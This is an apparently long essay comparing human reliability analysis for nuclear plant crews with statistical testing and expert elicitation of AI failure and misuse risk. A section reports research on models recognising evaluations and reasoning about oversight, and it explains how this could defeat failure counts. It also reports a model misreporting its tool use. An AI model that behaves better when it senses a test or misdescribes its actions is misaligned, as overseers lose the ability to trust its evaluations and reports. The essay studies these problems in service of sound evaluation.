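After the Halden study, Forester and colleagues had expected more disagreement than they found. They suggest that the plant visits may have reduced it, although the interviews also introduced new differences. American analysts may also be better at predicting American crews, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this, because crews at the two sites varied to a similar extent.

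Another possibility is that the analysts had learned from Halden. Some had taken part in both studies, and most knew the earlier results. They would have known, for example, that leaving out diagnosis had produced some of the worst estimates, and both ASEP teams now included it. Two of the three accidents also resembled those at Halden. If learning is the explanation, that is encouraging, because it means analysts can improve when they find out how crews performed. But most analysts never receive such feedback on the events they assess, so their estimates may agree less well.

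The spread also depends on the number of teams, because two estimates will usually be closer together than the highest and lowest of nine. Given the accuracy of Kirwan's analysts and the bell-curve assumption applied earlier to Ispra, two independent estimates would typically differ by about a factor of ten. Forester and colleagues found roughly the same difference within each method, so their result does not show that analysts had become more consistent since Kirwan's test.

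On the same assumptions, the highest of nine estimates would typically be about 500 times the lowest. For the harder events, it was only 10 to 30 times the lowest, though some of the high estimates must have been closer together because a probability cannot exceed 1.

For the same reason, it is hard to say how much the choice of method mattered. The wider spread across all nine teams does not show that the methods differed, because nine teams would show a wider spread than two even if they had all used one method. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other methods, but only two teams used it, and Forester and colleagues do not claim that any method was clearly better. The study does show that much of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same method.

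### IDHEAS and its test for consistency

The NRC and EPRI developed a method called IDHEAS AT-POWER partly to reduce differences between analysts. This version of the Integrated Human Event Analysis System covers accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor is producing power. The analyst diagrams what the crew must do and marks the critical tasks. For each one, the analyst goes through a list of 15 ways a crew can fail and rules out those that do not apply. For each remaining way, the analyst answers the questions in a decision tree, which lead to a probability that experts set in advance.

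Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, had four teams, two from industry and two from the NRC, apply the method after a two-day training course. The developers' own project team served as a fifth. All of them analysed the same five events and could interview the same operator. The researchers hid the probabilities at the ends of the trees and calculated the HEPs themselves, to keep the teams from steering towards a preferred answer.

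The five teams' estimates of human error probability spanned about one order of magnitude for three of the events, two orders for the fourth, and three for the fifth. The researchers saw no "strong evidence of inter-analyst consistency" in these preliminary results. For one event, all five teams agreed on the most likely way to fail, but between them they chose three neighbouring branches of the same tree, which alone produced a tenfold difference. For another, their estimates were close together although they disagreed about the most likely way to fail.

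The event with a spread of two orders of magnitude was the ordinary tube rupture from the American study, where the spread had been three. Most of the drop could be explained by having five teams instead of nine. If analysts were exactly as inconsistent as before, we would expect having fewer teams to reduce the spread to a little over two orders.

Before seeing the calculated HEPs, each team also wrote down the HEP it expected from its own understanding of the event. For the ordinary tube rupture, these expected values were within a factor of ten of one another, so applying the decision trees moved the teams' estimates further apart. On two harder events, the trees seemed to bring the estimates somewhat closer together. A single test with five teams can't settle whether the method helps overall, but it shows that a more detailed structure can create disagreements as well as remove them.

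The method made it much easier to find out why two teams disagreed, because each choice was on record and a reviewer could ask which one was right. But the method was slow to use. Most teams needed about 38 hours for each event, and they expected to need 16 to 24 even with practice. The NRC and EPRI have since added guidance on the treatment of very small failure probabilities, one of the problems found in the test.

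### More data from simulators

Better data could provide the baseline that analysts lack for easy tasks. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that the Halden project had studied sixty crews in more than 250 simulator runs since 2006. The NRC's SACADA database records how operators perform in their regular simulator training, and a South Korean programme called HuREX derives error rates from simulator records. The NRC has also compiled human error data from many published sources in IDHEAS-DATA, to support the probabilities in its newer methods.

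Training records are promising because every crew has to train regularly, so the records can cover far more attempts than an experiment. By the same Bayesian calculation as before, about 190 successes without a failure would bring the upper bound on a task's failure probability below 1 in 100. That would rule out some of the more pessimistic estimates for a well-practised task, but it would not distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

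Simulator data are harder to use for setting the multipliers for stress, training or poor displays. Bye explains that the Halden researchers could usually see where a crew had gone wrong but often could not attribute the failure to a single factor. For example, a crew might fail while following a poor procedure, but better training would have let it succeed with the same procedure. To measure the effect of one factor, researchers have to vary it while holding the others constant, and in the international study they did this only for the complexity of the accident.

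Even with accurate base rates and multipliers, analysts would have to work out what a crew will be doing at each point in an accident. In the American study, the teams that thought crews could protect the pump seals in time had mainly misjudged how long crews would take to notice the problem and reach the right step in the procedure. Going through the procedure minute by minute with a trainer could have corrected that mistake, but general error rates would not have.

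## What failure counts from tests can show about AI systems

An AI developer can run a model through a task millions of times and count the failures. These counts provide most of the evidence needed for modest claims about how often the model fails. When millions of people use a system, much lower failure rates matter, and claims about those rates still depend on judgement, as human reliability analysis does. The developer has to judge whether the tests resemble real use and whether the model behaves the same way in both.

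### The bound from a run without failures

Suppose that a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

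*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. A claim of one in a million needs about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that also depends on what was known before the test. (For fourteen clean runs, this method gives an upper bound of 0.19, against 0.13 with the Halden researchers' prior.)

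Failure counts from tests are good enough for many products. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. The company accepts the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong billing advice. About 120 test conversations without a serious failure would support that claim, if they were typical of real ones.

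A system used ten million times a day is much harder to test. At a failure rate of one in a million, it would still fail ten times a day. To show that it would fail less than once a year on average, the developer would need about eleven billion trials without a failure, which is three years' worth of use.

### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation commonly requires that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this limit is not too strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in thirty years. They also calculate that, for someone with no earlier reason to trust the software, *t* hours of testing without a failure shows only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. Showing an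 even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight-control program fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

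Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing much, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures by less than a factor of four. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a company has used the same method on five earlier systems and all five met their targets, the simplest Bayesian estimate still gives a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth will miss its target.

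Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives an input only once a month but that testers can run in a tenth of a second. Such a system would need about 16 days of testing for the same one-in-a-billion target. Language models are closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for users. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They observe that as computing gets cheaper, the number of tests matters less, and the main doubts are whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. These two problems are now often harder for AI developers than running enough tests.

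### Adding prior evidence

A system needs less testing if the assessor already has good reason to trust it. The usual Bayesian method requires a complete prior, but few people hold such detailed beliefs. They have to make up the missing details, which can determine the answer when a test produces no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

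Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*n* rule, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe.

Suppose that before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human. The odds that it is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must rise to 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. If *p* is the human death rate per mile, *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by roughly *e*ᵖⁿ, so the car must drive 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who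 starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which the test must multiply by 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than the standard calculation requires.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model with a claimed failure rate of one in a million. A developer who starts with 90% confidence in a rate 100 times lower, or one in 100 million, needs about 750,000 clean trials instead of three million. But it is hard to see what would justify that confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Those methods largely depend on understanding how a system works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Without such evidence, a developer who starts at 90% is largely assuming what the test was supposed to show.

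The conservative method also requires many more miles than the standard calculation when failures occur. To show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the standard calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have also looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

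The method uses a small sample of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. It converts each probability *p* in the sample to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and takes the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, and extends the line to rarer, higher scores. With 1,000 prompts, it can estimate the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

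Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, the same share that Kirwan's analysts achieved for human error. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The straight-line method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of about 250-fold. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

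In these experiments, the set of queries being predicted was at most about a thousand times larger than the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for the billions of queries a popular model receives, but they could not check this. They also assumed that the kinds of query stay the same, which is doubtful if attackers learn from their failures.

Testing only one answer per prompt can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

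Sampling on that scale takes a lot of computation, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. For example, if the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and rewording a request without any intent to trick the model could change the rate of harmful answers by orders of magnitude.

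Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied the same idea to the questions instead of the answers. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on a few values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a fraction in the problem was 2/7. By testing such values more often and correcting the estimate for this, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to reach the same precision. They could do this because they had defined every version of each problem and knew the right answers, which nobody has done for everything people might ask a chatbot.

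*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers, which is possible because the method needs only a model's outputs. The method generates prompts from a mathematical formula, then repeatedly focuses on those that produce longer answers while tracking how rare such prompts are. The result is the probability that a prompt drawn from that formula produces an excessively long answer. This is useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

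### Matching the tests to real use

The mix of tasks in a test can matter more than their number. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The model would succeed on about 87% of tasks for a user who drew nine in ten from the first set, and on about 59% for a user with the opposite mix. If the test's mix differs from the user's, running more trials with the same mix makes the developer's estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by the mismatch.

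People who want to misuse a model make failures more likely, because they choose prompts that are likely to work and can keep trying. If a request produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, someone who sends it 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The most direct way to match real use is to test a new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates with those from the test.

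Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, much closer than the estimates of human error described earlier. But most of the behaviours were common enough to count, and the previous model's rates already predicted the new ones well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. But it was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate had changed by at least half.

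The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools responded, and expect to be able to fix many of these differences. The method also cannot reliably find very rare failures. A million simulated conversations will probably contain no example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

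### Independence, grading and updates

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the 10,000 runs amount to only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Angell and colleagues found many prompts that fail only occasionally, so repeating a prompt can provide some new information. But Kim and colleagues' clusters show that it is a poor substitute for trying new prompts.

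Failures in real use can also come in clusters. Many conversations may depend on the same faulty document or broken tool, so a system that averages ten failures a day might have none for three months and then a thousand in one day. A developer could easily test the system during the quiet period and find no failures.

Failure counts also depend on how well the grader recognises failures. If the grader detects only half of them, finding none in *n* trials supports an upper bound of about 6/*n* on the failure probability, instead of 3/*n*. If the grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 10,000, three million trials produce about 300 false alarms for people to check. Human graders also miss errors, particularly on difficult questions.

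A failure count applies only to the system the developer tested. AI companies often change a model's instructions, filters and tools, as well as the model itself. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the instructions may explain some of this.

Evidence from an old version greatly reduces the testing a new version needs only if the assessor is nearly certain that the new version is no less safe. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has completed the 69 million miles in their earlier example and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the update made the car no less safe, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original car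 needed, because the assessor's 90% confidence applied to the old version, and further driving has to overcome the 20% doubt about the update.

### Models that recognise tests

A reactor crew in a simulator knows it is in an exercise, and language models can often tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure count will be too low however many trials the evaluators run.

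Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable the tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work, some from standard evaluations and some from real conversations, and asked it which were which. Depending on the group of evaluations, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people doing homework or trying out the model.

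This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, not that it normally considers whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore searched the model's written reasoning. In tests of whether it would cheat or scheme, it reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of those test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A grader judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments, though that judgement depends on the written reasoning being an accurate record.

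Even a small effect on behaviour could make a large count misleading. As an extreme case, suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 tests in 100. Of three million trials without a failure, only 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. An evaluator cannot fix this just by discarding the tests the model recognised, because the remaining tests may be the most ordinary ones, where it was unlikely to fail anyway.

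In the simulated deployments, which used real conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. But real conversations seldom contain situations where a catastrophic failure could occur, so evaluators have to construct them, and models recognise constructed tests much more easily.

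## Expert estimates of AI risk

Developers can test how a model responds to a request for ransomware, but not how many criminals will make such requests, how often they will attack, or how much their victims will lose. Researchers ask experts to estimate such quantities, much as ATHEANA's analysts ask a panel how often a false reading would mislead a crew. Recent studies of AI risk have used panels of nine to 272 people, and some have used language models in place of people. Researchers have been able to check a few forecasts of AI capabilities, but have had almost no chance to check the estimates of harm.

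### Delphi rounds

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity gives junior experts less reason to defer to famous ones, and the summary can help experts notice if they misread the question.

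SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Its experts make their first estimates alone, discuss them openly in a workshop, and then make a second set alone. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

Eliciting estimates this way can take months or years. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months. For NUREG-1150, the NRC's risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

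Estimates usually converge between rounds, but they do not necessarily become more accurate. Four experts might put a probability at 5%, 10%, 10% and 60%, and the fourth might come down to 20% after seeing the summary. That revision improves the panel's estimate if the fourth expert had misunderstood the question, but it discards the panel's best information if that expert was the only one who knew about a new method of attack. The experts' written reasons may show which of these happened, but the final average is the same in both cases.

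### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest way to combine a panel's answers is to weight every expert equally. In 1991, Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers fall below the first value, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third.

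Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much as the expert being scored did. Cooke multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody gains by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product, and the organisers can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor.

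In the following invented example, three experts answer ten test questions and then estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a company succeeds. Their ranges are equally narrow, so their weights depend only on calibration.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 4 | 3 | 2 |
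| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 72% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Estimated chance that the attack succeeds | 2% | 5% | 40% |

The panel's estimate is about 16% with equal weights but about 3% with Cooke's weights, because Cooke's method gives almost no weight to Expert C, whose ranges missed six answers out of ten.

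When there are few test questions, a single answer can greatly change an expert's weight. A and B differ by one answer, yet A gets more than twice B's weight. The method also relies on the test questions being similar to the real one. An expert who knows last year's ransomware statistics may be no better than anyone else at judging what next year's models will do. If Expert C were right about AI, the weighting would make the panel's estimate much worse.

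Weighting experts' estimates does not always change the answer much. A 2019 study used Cooke's method to combine 22 experts' estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Lorenz and Fritz found that its weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the median with equal weights.

None of the AI studies below weights its experts in this way, but three recruit superforecasters, who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments. This also selects people by their record, though mostly on geopolitical questions, which are even further from AI misuse.

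### From test scores to cyber risk

Evaluators can measure how well a model solves security exercises, but someone has to judge what the score means for real attacks. In a study published in March 2025, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to make that judgment for one step of an attack, the development of malware. As Lorenz and Fritz describe it, the experts started from a 25% chance that an attacker would succeed without a language model. They then estimated the chance of success with one, given the hardest exercise the model could solve out of five from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

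One of the two panels that answered these questions gave consistently lower estimates than the other, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. That gap is large relative to a starting value of 25%. Using the same questions and format therefore does not remove the effect of who answers. Teams that applied the same human reliability method disagreed in a similar way.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the approach to whole attacks by modeling nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates expected annual damage by multiplying together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

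Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, which would have required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time.

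The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the exercises got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreements about quantities still have a large effect on the result. If one expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each three times another's, their totals differ 27-fold even if they agree on every probability.

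The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average recognised that they might be wrong and gave wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. By this measure, some experts adjusted their confidence much better than others. It doesn't show who was accurate, because the whole group could have been wrong.

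Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. With nine experts, one such answer can noticeably change an average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and present them as a starting point for criticism.

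### Computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) examined a narrower danger. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The most damaging worms have relied on what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits, which need no action by the user, give the attacker extensive control, and work against widely used software. They estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

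Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts estimated how the risk in 2026 would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit in three months. They were told to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The table gives their median answers.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
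| Increase over the chance without it | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all worms, without the capability | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all worms, with the capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The experts' probability of a very damaging worm was nearly three times the other group's, but the two groups agreed closely on how much the capability would multiply that probability. They disagreed about which attackers would be responsible. Halstead and Righetti combined estimates of attackers' abilities and willingness in a simple risk model, and the 90% intervals for expected damage spanned one to two orders of magnitude.

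The form of the question also made a large difference to the estimates. Halstead and Righetti used the experts' answers about a $10 billion worm to calculate an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year without the AI capability. When the experts instead divided their probability among bands of total damage, the result was $15 billion. For superforecasters, the two figures were about $1 billion and $10 billion. The second question also covered smaller worms, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage. They consider the higher figures implausible because damage since 2009 has averaged about $1 billion a year.

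A few very unlikely outcomes may explain much of the gap. The median expert gave a probability of 0.095% to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That range alone adds between about $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected loss. Even its lower end is more than six times the worst case that Halstead and Righetti think plausible. Few people can intuitively distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, but here the difference changes the expected loss by billions of dollars.

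Unlike the SaferAI panel, these respondents could not revise their answers after discussion, so the survey was not a Delphi study. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report. Only four answered a second survey about attackers' abilities and willingness. Halstead and Righetti describe their numbers as order-of-magnitude guides.

### A panel of 272 experts

A larger panel reduces the influence of any one person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds in late 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts estimated the severity of only those they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years.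 The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no further measures. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, cost-effective measures, that estimate fell to 12%, and none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

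The 21.5% average has a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which is narrower than the ranges in the worm study. This interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so it would get narrower with more experts even if all of them were wrong. An average of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which most people say 5% and a few say 80%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was.

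The experts may also have had different events in mind, since a $100 billion fraud and a pandemic could both reach the top level. Saeri and colleagues used a financial threshold of $10 billion in pilot tests, then raised it because some harms already cost more than that each year. They warn that small changes to these definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They describe the figures as summaries of belief and do not claim that events given a 10% probability would happen 10% of the time.

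Readers cannot add up the risks either. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. The researchers did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn against inferring it because the outcomes are probably related. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

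The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the experts rated the subjects they work on. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than superforecasters do, as they did in the worm study. The specialists may still be right, since they may know something the forecasters do not.

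### Forecasts checked against later results

Some capability forecasts have already failed. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% assuming language models reached several levels of capability. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

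One of the assumed capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The researchers then measured virologists' scores on the test and found that language models had already matched them. The panel was therefore wrong by at least several years about something researchers could check immediately.

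The worm forecasts seem to have had the same problem. The median expert expected AI to enable moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster expected it around 2029 or 2030. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model produced 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox security flaws it was given, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti do not think AI had met their full definition, partly because Anthropic had not released Mythos without safeguards, but they say the forecasts now look too late.

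The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a 2025 randomised trial, in which the organisation Active Site tested whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved much closer together after they had seen the results and one another's forecasts.

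These checks cover what AI can do and how much it helps people in a laboratory, but not how likely an epidemic would then be. Someone can misjudge when a capability will arrive and still be right about its consequences. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, since the chance of that is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%.

A forecast that places a capability too late can still distort decisions. A developer who believed that models would match expert virologists only after 2030 would have planned around the 0.3% estimate, and might have postponed the safeguards that the same experts thought would cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

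### Language models in place of experts

Panels of language models are cheap and quick to run, and researchers can run them again whenever a new AI system appears. In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues proposed a Delphi study in which language models play all the experts, to estimate the probability that the most basic claims in a safety case are true. They argue that outsiders could reproduce such estimates and inspect the reasoning more easily than with human experts. This would help a regulator that distrusts a developer's private judgement, but the estimates could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

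SaferAI used simulated experts for the eight kinds of attack that its human panel did not assess. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and first tested this panel on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, so its estimates of total risk were also lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did.

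The experts were less consistent in another way, because their risk estimates sometimes fell as the exercises got harder. This should never have happened, since the instructions said that a model that could solve a hard exercise could also solve all the easier ones. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results.

For two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI made attacks less harmful than no AI at all. Part of the reason they gave was that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. Another part was a side effect of their narrow ranges. For quantities, the SaferAI model calculates an average as

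(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6.

If the original estimate for some quantity is 10, with a range of 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10, which cuts the estimated risk by more than half.

Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of five simulated experts on published scores of AI agents from three sets of security exercises. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels did badly when the researchers hid the agents' names, so their estimates seem to have relied on prior information about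 each agent.

The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges from lowest to highest plausible value contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the exercise. Lorenz and Fritz say readers should not treat these ranges as calibrated intervals, and anyone who took them as 90% intervals would be far too confident.

These scores are also easier to estimate than risk. The panel had the results of similar agents on the same exercises, but there is no comparable record of epidemics caused with help from increasingly capable AI. In one of the three sets, the panel made its largest error when the hidden agent was better than every agent it had seen. Estimating the risk from future models requires the same kind of extrapolation.

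### What agreement between panels proves

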